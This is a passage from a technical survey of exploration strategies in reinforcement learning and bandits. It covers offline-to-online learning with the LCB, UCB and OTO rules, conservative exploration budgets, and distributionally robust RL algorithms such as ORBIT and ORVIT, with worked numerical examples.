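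Both methods treat estimates from scarce data as unreliable, but AQ-BRMDP responds by avoiding actions that might turn out badly, while EUBRL explores to learn more. Both hold the belief fixed while planning, so both need a substitute for the value of information.

EUBRL has the stronger theoretical guarantee. For large $T$, its regret grows as $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$, which matches the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability in each environment, not just on average over a prior, although the Bayesian version requires a suitable class of priors. Another theorem bounds the number of steps on which the policy is worse than optimal by more than a chosen amount.

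EUBRL did best where rewards were rare and far away. On a five-state chain, it earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for a planner that used the average environment and no bonus. Three older bonus methods earned between 3,430 and 3,465, so most of the advantage came from having a bonus. On a deterministic problem with two loops, EUBRL earned 395 and the planner without a bonus earned 233.

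Mistakes did little harm in DeepSea, one of the hardest tests, where the agent must cross a square grid to find its only large reward. The penalty for a full crossing is 0.01, the reward averages 1, and the agent restarts after every episode. Ma and Lee did not test a problem like the frozen lake with its dangerous shortcut, and Song and colleagues did not use EUBRL as a baseline.

### When to delay exploration, and how a schedule fails

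Early caution is more valuable when a bad trial causes a large loss and evidence will arrive without a trial. Take the two-option example with $p = 0.3$ and 100 rounds, and suppose outside evidence will reveal the answer after $k$ rounds. Waiting is better than an immediate trial only for $k = 1$ if a bad trial loses 3, but for any $k$ up to 58 if it loses 100.

Because the priors in AQ-BRMDP are independent, the agent learns nothing about an action itself while avoiding it. It can still learn the value of its alternatives and of the states that the avoided action could lead to. For example, if the safe route across a lake turns out to be nearly as short as the shortcut, the agent has little reason to test the shortcut. Waiting would be more useful in a model where evidence about one action also informed estimates of similar actions.

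If a schedule rises too slowly, the problem can end before the agent explores. With $\delta = 5$, the agent in the two-option example never tries the uncertain option if there are 25 rounds or fewer, although trying it is worthwhile with only two rounds. A schedule tied to elapsed time also encourages exploration at the wrong time when the number of rounds is fixed. An agent that maximises expected value becomes less willing to explore as the rounds run out, whereas a rising quantile makes the agent most willing to explore at the end. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting without a fixed end, which gives the future the same weight at every step.

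No schedule can do much about a confidently wrong prior. If the agent in the opening example starts with a prior equivalent to 99 failures and one success, it values the action at only 0.23 out of 10 even at level 0.9, whatever the action's true value. EUBRL has the same weakness. Ma and Lee construct a two-option problem where a wrong prior leaves so little apparent uncertainty that the agent will probably keep choosing the worse option indefinitely.

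The risk level can also rise too far. Under AQ-BRMDP's schedule, the level for a neglected action approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds $1-p$ for any positive $p$. With $\delta = 5$, the agent in the two-option example would, after about 1,900 rounds, try an option that had a 0.1 per cent chance of being good and would otherwise end all reward. Conditional value at risk is safer in this respect because it approaches expected value as its level approaches 1, and an agent using expected value would reject this gamble. But it never exceeds expected value, so a planner that uses it and ignores future learning could remain in the self-confirming trap.

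## Past data, a short future and a long one

Many agents start with records of decisions that someone else made. A company has years of clicks on the old version of its website, and a hospital has the outcomes of the treatments its doctors preferred. In offline-to-online learning, an agent receives such a data set and then acts for $T$ rounds. The number of rounds still to come matters most here, as it does in Bayesian planning, whereas quantile schedules become bolder as rounds pass. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares a pessimistic rule with an optimistic one over short and long horizons, and then combines them.

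### The LCB and UCB rules

Suppose there are $K$ options and the data set contains $m_i$ results from option $i$, or $m$ results in total. Once the agent has used option $i$ another $T_i$ times, its confidence interval for the option's mean payoff is

$$\hat\mu_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2(m_i + T_i)}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the old and new results together and $\delta$ sets the probability of error. UCB, the upper confidence bound rule described earlier, uses the option whose interval has the highest upper end. The lower-confidence-bound rule (LCB) uses the option whose interval has the highest lower end.

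Suppose option A has averaged 0.60 over 900 observations and option B has averaged 0.55 over 100. With $\delta = 0.01$, the interval is 0.546 to 0.654 for A and 0.387 to 0.713 for B. LCB picks A, and UCB picks B.

An agent that follows LCB will keep picking A, because B's interval cannot change while nobody uses B. For A, Sentenac and colleagues use the highest lower end reached so far, which can only rise. If the agent used the current lower end instead, only a long run of bad results from A could lead it to try B. Without such a run, it would never find out whether B was better, which is the problem passive learners have.

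### Regret against two benchmarks

Sentenac and colleagues measured regret against the best option and also against the logging policy, the rule that produced the data. They model this policy as choosing option $i$ with probability $m_i/m$. Anyone replacing a working system wants at least to match it. In the example, the logging policy earns 0.595 per round if the past averages are accurate.

The table shows how worst-case regret grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $m_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-observed option.

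| Rule and benchmark | $T = 1$ | $T = m$ | $T$ much larger than $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, best option | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{Km}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| LCB, best option | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $m/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $T/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ |
| UCB, logging policy | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | at most $\sqrt{Km}$ | at most $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| LCB, logging policy | at most $\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}/m$ | at most $\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}$ | at most $T\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}/m$ |

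Measured against the best option, LCB and UCB are equally good when only one decision remains. LCB does worst when the least-observed option is the best one but had unlucky results in the data, so LCB passes it over. UCB does worst when the least-observed option is bad but UCB chooses it because its interval is wide. The loss from either mistake can be about as large as the width of the interval.

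Comparison with the logging policy separates LCB from UCB because the logging policy, like LCB, seldom chose the least-observed option. LCB therefore loses little relative to that policy when it passes over this option and it is good, while UCB loses nearly the full difference in value between the options when it picks this one and it is bad. With 900 and 100 observations, the entries for $T = 1$ are 0.04 for LCB and 0.10 for UCB.

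Over a long horizon, UCB has the advantage because its loss per round fades, while LCB can repeat the same mistake in every round. Sentenac and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret against the best option below

$$\frac{T}{31} \sqrt{\max_{J} \frac{|J|}{T - 1 + \sum_{j \in J} m_j}}$$

where $J$ is any group of options and $|J|$ is the number of options in it. UCB matches this at every horizon, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. In the example, the group that makes the bound largest is B alone when $T = 1$, and both options when $T$ is 10,000. Gaps in the old data therefore matter most at first, and later the number of options matters more.

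How long it takes for UCB to catch up depends on the coverage of the data, meaning how the observations are spread over the options. The two rules' bounds against the logging policy cross at

$$T = \frac{K m^2}{\big(\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}\big)^2}$$

With 20 options and 2,000 observations, the crossing comes at 2,000 rounds if the observations are spread evenly over all the options, and at 20,000 if they are split between two. With even data, UCB's bounds are no worse than LCB's at any horizon. If all the data come from one option, LCB always uses that option and so exactly matches the logging policy.

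Performance also depends on whether the data cover good options. LCB does well when an expert produced the data, because the best option then has a narrow interval. If the best option is missing from the data, LCB never tries it. Coverage matters in problems with many states too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas methods without pessimism need data that cover every policy under consideration.

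### Conservative bandits

An agent that wants the advantages of both rules needs some way to limit what it loses by exploring. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, had introduced one for a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its current revenue at any time. If the default option earns $\mu_0$ on average and the company tolerates a loss of a fraction $\epsilon$, the requirement is

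$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $I_s$ is the option used in round $s$. The exploration budget is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. Each round of the default adds $\epsilon\mu_0$ to the budget, and the agent may explore when doing so cannot make the budget negative.

In the original two-option example, the known option gives a reward of 5 and the untried one gives 9 or 2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent's average reward must be at least 4.5 at all times. Each round of the known option is 0.5 above that requirement, and a bad trial is 2.5 below it, so the agent can first try the other option in round 6. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it must wait until round 60. If the untried option is good, the agent loses 4 in reward for each round it waits.

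The simplest way to meet the constraint is to use the default until the budget can cover the most a learning algorithm might lose, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, instead decides in each round whether to use the default. It finds the option that UCB would pick and calculates a lower confidence bound on the budget after using it. If the bound is not negative, it uses that option, and otherwise it uses the default.

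Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of the simple method can reach $\sqrt{KT}/(\epsilon\mu_0)$, compared with

$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\epsilon\mu_0}$$

for Conservative UCB. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and $\epsilon\mu_0 = 0.05$, these come to 4,000 and 280. Wu and colleagues prove that some additional loss of order $K/(\epsilon\mu_0)$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only to the total after the last round.

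In simulations, an algorithm required to meet the constraint only at the end had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

Wu and colleagues also remarked that, when exploration is too risky, an agent could use the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the default. Sentenac and colleagues built their OTO ("offline to online") algorithm around this idea.

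### How OTO chooses between the rules

OTO has no default with a known payoff, so it derives a safe benchmark from the data. Let $\ell$ be the highest lower end of any interval at the start. The benchmark is

$$\gamma = \ell - \alpha\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}}{m} \sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer chooses. The quantity $\beta$ limits how far LCB can fall short of the logging policy in one round. The highest lower end is at least as high as the average of all the lower ends, weighted by how often the logging policy used each option. That average is within $\beta$ of the logging policy's true mean, as long as the intervals contain the true means.

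In each round $t$, OTO finds UCB's choice and calculates the budget that would remain if it used that option:

$$B(t) = \sum_i T_i^U\,(\underline\mu_i - \gamma) + (\underline\mu_U - \gamma) + (T^L + T - t)\,\alpha\beta$$

Here $\underline\mu_i$ is the lower end for option $i$, and $\underline\mu_U$ is the lower end for UCB's choice. $T_i^U$ is the number of times OTO has used option $i$ on UCB's recommendation, and $T^L$ is the number of times it has followed LCB. OTO follows UCB if $B(t)$ is positive and LCB otherwise.

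Putting $\ell - \alpha\beta$ in place of $\gamma$ makes the formula easier to interpret. The terms in $\alpha\beta$ add up to $T\alpha\beta$, so

$$B(t) = T\alpha\beta - \sum_{\text{UCB rounds}} (\ell - \underline\mu)$$

where the sum includes the proposed round. OTO thus starts with an allowance of $T\alpha\beta$ and charges each exploratory round the amount by which the option's lower end falls short of $\ell$. It recalculates the charges as evidence arrives. If an option's lower end rises, its earlier trials become cheaper too, and once the lower end passes $\ell$, they add to the budget.

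The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the allowance. At zero, OTO never explores and is the same as LCB. A large $\alpha$ makes OTO behave like UCB.

In the example with options A and B, $\ell$ is 0.546 and $\beta$ is 0.130. A first trial of B counts $0.546 - 0.387 = 0.159$ against the allowance. With $\alpha = 1$, the allowance is 0.130 per round of the horizon, so OTO tries B in the first round if $T$ is at least 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the allowance is 0.013 per round, so $T$ must be at least 13.

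Now suppose B is in fact better than A and its new results average 0.65. The next table shows how often OTO would use B when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is still 0.01.

| Rounds in total | Allowance | Rounds in which OTO uses B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 8 |
| 400 | 5.21 | 58 |
| 500 | 6.51 | 500 |

With 400 rounds, the allowance runs out after 58 trials. OTO then returns to A and stays there, because using A provides no new information about B and doesn't add to the allowance. With 500 rounds, the allowance lasts through the stage of exploration that draws on it most heavily. After 314 trials, B's lower end passes 0.546, and choosing B no longer reduces the allowance.

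### An unknown horizon

When the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with an assumed horizon of $\tilde T = 2$ rounds and doubles $\tilde T$ whenever the round number exceeds it. Each doubling enlarges the allowance, so OTO explores in bursts. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, if B still averages 0.55, OTO would try B once in round 9, once in round 17 and three times from round 33. In practice, Sentenac and colleagues also shrink $\delta$ over the rounds so that the intervals remain reliable over a long run.

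The doubling also affects when the guarantee applies. When the horizon is known, OTO may use its whole allowance at the start, including what later safe rounds will add, so it can be well behind the logging policy halfway through. Conservative UCB can explore only after earlier safe rounds have built up enough allowance. If OTO had to do the same in the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, it would first try B in round 13.

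### What OTO guarantees

With probability at least $1 - 2T\delta$, OTO's regret against the logging policy after $T$ rounds is at most

$$T(1+\alpha)\beta$$

if it knows the horizon, and at most $T(1+2\alpha)\beta$ if it does not. LCB's bound has the same leading term without the $\alpha$. Sentenac and colleagues state the result for every round up to $T$, but for a known horizon their proof establishes it only for the last one. With doubling it does hold throughout, because $\tilde T$ is never more than twice the number of the current round.

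Against the best option, regret is at most

$$\sum_i \Delta_i \max\Big(\frac{4\ln(K/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2} - m_i,\; 0\Big) + \frac{12K\ln(K/\delta)}{\alpha\beta} + K$$

where the sum runs over the inferior options and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best mean payoff and option $i$'s. The sum resembles the bound for UCB. Each inferior option needs a certain number of observations before the agent can rule it out, and the old data count towards that number. The term with $\alpha\beta$ is the price of the budget, and it does not grow with the horizon except through $\delta$.

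These bounds describe growth rates better than they describe small problems. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, OTO could lose 0.26 per round to the logging policy without violating its guarantee, even though the options' averages differ by only 0.05. The budget adds a term of about 977 when $\alpha = 1$ and ten times that when $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Experiments with OTO

Sentenac and colleagues first simulated 20 options that paid either 1 or 0. The data set contained 200 observations of each of ten options and none of the others. In one environment, the ten observed options paid 1 with probability 0.5 and the other ten with probability 0.25. The second environment was the same except that one unobserved option paid 1 with probability 0.75. They ran each rule 200 times over 200 rounds and 200 times over 2,000 rounds.

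LCB did better than UCB at both horizons when the familiar options were the best. When the best option was missing from the data, LCB still did better over 200 rounds because UCB had no time to benefit from exploring. Over 2,000 rounds, UCB was far ahead. OTO with $\alpha = 0.2$ began by following UCB in all four cases. Over 2,000 rounds with a better option to find, it never switched to LCB. In the other three cases, it ran out of budget and then followed LCB to the end.

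They also tested a budget that gave more credit for safe rounds as the evidence about the safe option improved. That version resumed exploring late in the run, when the results were least useful, and did worse.

Another test used more than 11 million records of mobile advertisements. Each option was a model that predicts which of ten advertisements a user is most likely to click. A model already in use had produced all the past data, and the agent had to decide whether to replace it with one of six others. When one of the six was better, LCB earned more than UCB over 3,000 rounds and less over 300,000. When all six were worse, LCB earned more over both. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1, OTO earned close to as much as the better rule in every case.

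The advertisement data also show that choosing a model by comparing all of them on past results can be misleading. The model that came out best had an average prediction error of 0.566 on data collected by the current model, whose own error was 0.666. On a random sample of advertisements, however, the selected model's error was 0.640 and the current model's was 0.394. The selected model also did worse than the bandit algorithms at both horizons.

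### Posterior sampling as an alternative

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that no rule can resolve the conflict in the worst case. When an option has little past data, either trying it or ignoring it could be a serious mistake, depending on the environment. They instead judge rules by average regret over a prior and recommend posterior sampling, which in a bandit problem picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

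With 0-or-1 payoffs and a uniform prior, an agent using posterior sampling would choose option B about 16 per cent of the time in the first round. UCB would always choose it and LCB never would.

For problems with many states and a linear structure, Hu and colleagues prove that average regret over $T$ steps is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{C} + T} - \sqrt{\frac{N}{C}}$$

where $N$ is the number of past observations and $C$ is larger when they cover the best policies poorly. With 10,000 past observations and 100 steps, this is 0.5 if $C$ is 1 and 4.1 if $C$ is 100, compared with 10 if there are no past data. The loss in the first step also shrinks as $N/C$ grows, so a large, relevant data set prevents a sudden drop in performance.

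Posterior sampling needs no budget and no $\alpha$, but it does not account for the horizon. With one round left, it would still choose B 16 per cent of the time, although the result could not inform any later choice.

### Options with shared structure

OTO treats each option separately, so its regret grows with the number of options. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to options described by $d$ numbers, where the average payoff is a linear function of those numbers. Results from one option then improve the estimates for the others, and regret depends on $d$ instead of the number of options.

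Their algorithm, LinOtO, also switches between optimistic and pessimistic choices, but it counts only budget from past rounds. Its regret against the best option grows at most as $d\sqrt{T}$, plus a budget term that depends on $T$ only through logarithmic factors. Its loss per round against the logging policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

In a simulation with 100 options, $d = 20$ and 100 past observations of ten inferior options, LinOtO stayed close to the pessimistic rule over 1,000 rounds and came to resemble the optimistic rule over 8,000. Each result is an average of only five runs. Chandak and colleagues point out that their bound against the logging policy depends on the total number of past observations, not on how well they cover the options. They also assume that whoever collected the data fixed the number of observations of each option in advance, but real logging policies often react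 to results.

Other papers constrain exploration differently. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) compares the agent with a baseline policy whose choices can vary from case to case, such as a company's existing strategy. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the baseline's reward, so the agent cannot use earlier rewards to offset the loss from an experiment. In the original two-option example, it could risk a reward of 2 instead of 5 only if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.6.

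In *SHPRR* (2026), the agent has a fixed limit on its total shortfall against a baseline that it cannot use itself. A limit of 3 would allow exactly one bad trial in the two-option example. The agent can recover a loss only by finding an option that beats the baseline.

Learning is easier when the baseline gives every action some probability. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues for payoffs that an adversary may choose. With such a baseline, an agent's expected loss against the baseline can stay constant while its regret against the best action grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

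### Budgets when actions change the state

In a bandit problem, an agent can always rebuild its budget by returning to the default. This may fail in a Markov decision process because exploration can leave the agent in a state that the baseline policy would never have reached (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*).

For example, suppose a shop's usual ordering policy earns 5 a day and the owner tolerates a 10 per cent loss. An experiment leaves the shelves empty, so the usual policy earns only 1 a day until new stock arrives. The shop needs 4.5 a day to stay within the limit, so each day of the usual, "safe" policy now reduces the budget by 3.5.

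Garcelon and colleagues also had difficulty defining the constraint. If the agent's actual rewards had to match the baseline's at all times, even the best policy could violate the constraint through bad luck. A constraint on long-run averages is no better, because a policy with a good average can earn little at first. They chose to require that the expected total reward of the policies the agent has followed be at least a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned from the start.

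At the start of each stage, the algorithm proposes an optimistic policy and calculates a pessimistic estimate of that policy's rewards. If the policy might violate the constraint, the algorithm uses the baseline instead, and it learns from the baseline's results too. The analysis assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent traps.

When the problem restarts after a fixed number of steps, the budget again behaves much as it does in a bandit. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) cites a lower bound for a limit on cumulative losses over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions:

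$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa + \Delta_0)}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy and $\kappa$ is the loss per episode that the designer tolerates. As in conservative bandits, the constraint adds a term that does not grow with the number of episodes. This term is small when the baseline is nearly optimal, because an agent then loses little by using the baseline.

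### When the old environment differs from the new one

OTO and LinOtO assume that the options' rewards have not changed since the old data were collected. Zhang and Sinclair (2026) drop this assumption in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*. One of their examples is a retailer that uses sales of existing products to plan the stock of a new one. Their algorithm makes one estimate from the new data alone and another from the old and new data together, and uses whichever is more reliable. Its regret bound is never worse than that of the same method without old data, and is lower when the old data are informative.

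When the old data have poor coverage, the environments must be more alike for those data to help. The difference between the environments, divided by a measure of coverage, must be below a threshold that depends on the number of new episodes. The agent must also know an upper limit on this difference in advance.

Zhang and Sinclair advise against pessimism when preparing estimates from the old data, because the best policy in the old environment may work poorly in the new one. An agent that stays close to what worked before may protect itself against the wrong dangers. They recommend extracting as much information as possible from the data and choosing a policy later.

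*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks with neural networks. It compares policies that were trained on the same past data but give different weight to predicted reward and to avoiding uncertain predictions. The most pessimistic policy earned the most reward when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one earned the most when the rewards and dynamics changed. The reversal also appeared in four other settings, with different tasks and data quality.

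The method in that paper therefore trains a pool of policies with different levels of pessimism. Once the agent starts to act, the method uses a bandit algorithm to pick a policy at each step based on the current state, and fine-tunes that policy on the new data. It had the best average performance among the methods tested on both familiar and new tasks. Unlike OTO, it has no budget that limits how far the agent can fall behind the policy that produced the data.

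## Exploring to find a policy that will stay robust

Conservative bandits and OTO limit an agent's losses while it explores. In another group of problems, the agent explores to find a robust policy. For example, an engineer may train a controller in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where conditions differ in ways nobody can predict exactly. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists healthcare, inventory control and autonomous driving as fields where collecting data in the real setting can be costly or impossible. The agent can act only in the training environment, but its goal is to find a policy that does well in the worst environment close to that one.

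### Robust regret

Let $P^\circ$ be the transition probabilities of the training environment, which the agent does not know at first, and let $\mathcal{U}_\rho(P^\circ)$ be the ambiguity set of all environments within a distance $\rho$ of it. The robust value of a policy is its worst-case value over that set:

$$V^\rho(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\rho(P^\circ)} V(\pi, P)$$

Training consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Its robust regret is

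$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ \max_\pi V^\rho(\pi) - V^\rho(\pi_k) \Big]$$

Suppose one policy earns 10 in training and 4 in the worst nearby environment, while a second earns 8 and 7. Each episode in which the agent uses the first policy adds 7 − 4 = 3 to its robust regret. The rewards it collects during training are not part of this calculation.

The designer chooses the radius $\rho$ to cover differences between training and use, and it does not shrink as data arrive. The agent learns only the centre of the set. A common measure of distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, Nature can move up to 0.1 of probability from good outcomes to bad ones, separately for each state and action.

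### States that training never visits

Unlike an agent that only needs to do well in the training environment, a robust agent must account for states it never reaches there, because it may reach them if the environment changes. Lu and colleagues prove that this requirement can make learning impossible.

Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives no reward. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$, but the agent does not know which action is which.

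Let $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Every policy earns 3 in training. In the worst case, Nature moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 and lowers the two chances of recovery to 0.8 and 0.1. A policy with the right action in the bad state then earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 2.79$$

and a policy with the wrong action earns 2.72. The agent never sees the bad state, so it can only guess. However it guesses, it loses at least 0.035 per episode on average in one of the two possible environments, or 350 over 10,000 episodes. By joining several copies of this problem together, Lu and colleagues obtain a regret of at least order $\rho H K$ for any algorithm.

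They call this problem support shift, because the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Learning remains hard if training reaches the bad state very rarely. If the chance is $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, an agent with 30 steps would need about a billion attempts to see the state once. The agent would avoid this difficulty if it could query a simulator about any state or had past data covering the bad state. Most earlier theory on learning robust policies assumed one or the other.

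The problem disappears if the worst state is worth nothing whatever the agent does there. Lu and colleagues call this condition vanishing minimal value. It would hold in the example if the bad state never led back to the good one. Nature then does the most harm by moving probability to the worthless state, where the agent has no useful decision to make. In terms of the training distribution of the next state's value,

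$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[V] = (1-\rho)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(V)$$

so the agent can compute the worst case from states it does see. In one of their applications, a shop orders stock without knowing how demand will shift, and the condition holds because the model includes an emergency state from which the shop cannot recover.

Under this condition, their algorithm OPROVI-TV finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value after a number of episodes of order

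$$\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, \frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 steps and a radius of 0.2, the bound is a quarter of the corresponding one for ordinary learning. A wider ambiguity set makes learning easier here because Nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step. An advantage from being in a good state therefore lasts about $1/\rho$ steps at most, which leaves the agent less to estimate.

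### The supremal visitation ratio

Many problems have no worthless state, or use a measure of distance for which such a state does not help. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure how far the worst case departs from what the agent can see in training. Let $d_h^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and $q_h^\pi(s)$ the same probability in the worst environment for that policy. The supremal visitation ratio is

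$$C = \sup_{\pi, h, s} \frac{q_h^\pi(s)}{d_h^\pi(s)}$$

Without any shift, $C$ is 1. In Lu and colleagues' example it is infinite, because training never reaches the bad state.

One of He and colleagues' simulations illustrates a large ratio. The agent reaches a fork with probability $\beta$ and otherwise gets a reward of 1/2. At the fork, one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and the other nine do so with probability 1/2. With a total-variation radius of 1/3, Nature can raise the chance of reaching the fork to $\beta + 1/3$ and lower the chances of success from 5/6 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1/6. The ratio is largest for failure after the best action, which has probability $\beta/6$ in training and $(\beta + 1/3)/2$ in the worst case. Dividing the second by the first gives $C = 3 + 1/\beta$.

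If $\beta$ is 0.01, $C$ is 103. In 1,000 episodes the agent reaches the fork about ten times, enough to try each action about once. Choosing a wrong action there lowers the average reward by only 0.003 in training but by 0.11 in the worst case, where the best possible reward is 0.5. An ordinary learner would be right to give the fork little attention. In the 1,000-episode simulation, the learned policy's worst-case reward fell as $\beta$ decreased.

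He and colleagues prove that their algorithm ORBIT has robust regret of order $\sqrt{C S^3 A H^4 K}$ for total variation, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow as a power of $K$, and that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{CK}$ in some environment. The two bounds match in their dependence on $C$ and $K$, but not on the other quantities. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $C$, so a ratio of 103 requires about a hundred times as many episodes as a ratio of 1.

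If nothing limits how much more often the agent can reach a state in the worst case than in training, learning can take a number of episodes exponential in the size of the problem. In the paper's hardest example for total variation, the radius is 1/2 and the agent reaches a critical state in training with probability $1/(2^{2A+1} - 2)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten actions, that is about once in 2.1 million episodes, but in the worst case the agent reaches the state slightly more than half the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is $2^{2A}$, and regret over $K$ episodes is at least of order $2^A\sqrt{K}$.

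### Optimism inside a pessimistic objective

An agent that wants a robust policy still has to explore, because it does not know $P^\circ$. ORBIT, like most of these algorithms, computes a worst-case value from its estimated model and then adds a bonus for uncertainty about that model. At step $h$, it values action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{ \hat r(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\rho(\hat P)} \mathbb{E}_P[\hat V(s')] + b(s,a),\;\; H - h + 1 \Big\}$$

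where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, $b$ is a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and $H-h+1$ is the most the agent could still collect. The agent takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$.

In the earlier example, an action led to a state worth 10 in 60 per cent of its trials and otherwise to one worth 0. A margin of 0.1 for Nature lowered the action's value from 6 to 5. A bonus based on the Hoeffding radius at 95 per cent confidence would add 4.3 to this robust value of 5 after 10 trials, but only 0.4 after 1,000. The agent would prefer this action to a familiar one with a robust value of 5.5 for about 738 trials, and then switch.

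The deduction for Nature's interference stays at 1 throughout because no amount of training could rule out the changes it covers, while the bonus fades as training removes ignorance. Caution and optimism therefore do not cancel out, although they can when both come from the same lack of data.

But a bonus can only attract an agent to states it can reach. In Lu and colleagues' example, both actions in the bad state would keep their full bonus forever, because no policy visits that state in training.

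He and colleagues tested ORBIT on the frozen lake problem. They trained policies for 1,000 episodes of 25 steps, then tested them on a lake where the agent's chosen move was sometimes reversed. The robust policies earned more than the ordinary one in most cases. However, the experiments used a much smaller bonus than the theory requires, so they support the general approach more than the specific guarantee. With 16 states, four actions and an error probability of 0.05, the theoretical bonus for total variation would fall below 1, the largest total reward available, only after about 38 million visits to one state and action.

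### Assumptions and rates

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, object that nobody knows in advance whether an environment has a worthless state or a moderate visitation ratio. Their algorithm ORVIT also adds a bonus to a worst-case value. It measures distance either by relative entropy or by the chi-squared divergence,

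$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, P^\circ) = \sum_s P^\circ(s) \Big( \frac{P(s)}{P^\circ(s)} - 1 \Big)^2$$

The table compares the fastest-growing term of each regret bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

| Algorithm | Distance | Main assumption | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | Total variation | Worst state has value zero | $\sqrt{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, H^2 S A K}$ |
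| ORBIT | Total variation | Moderate $C$ | $\sqrt{C H^4 S^3 A K}$ |
| ORBIT | Chi-squared | Moderate $C$ | $(1+\sqrt{\rho})\sqrt{C H^4 S^3 A K}$ |
| ORBIT | Relative entropy | Moderate $C$, known $p_{\min}$ | $\big(1 + \frac{H\sqrt{S}}{\rho\, p_{\min}}\big)\sqrt{C H^2 S A K}$ |
| ORVIT | Chi-squared | None stated | $\sqrt{(1+\rho) H^4 S A K}$ |
| ORVIT | Relative entropy | Positive $p_{\min}$ | $\sqrt{H^4 e^{2H^2} S A K / (p_{\min}\, \rho^2)}$ |

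ORVIT's bounds do not contain $C$. Ghosh and colleagues explain that rarely visited states cause problems under total variation but not under the other two distances, which treat uncertainty more smoothly. This is partly true for a single step. Neither of those distances lets Nature use an outcome that is impossible in training, and He and colleagues' hard examples for them need a very large radius, about 524,000 for chi-squared with ten actions.

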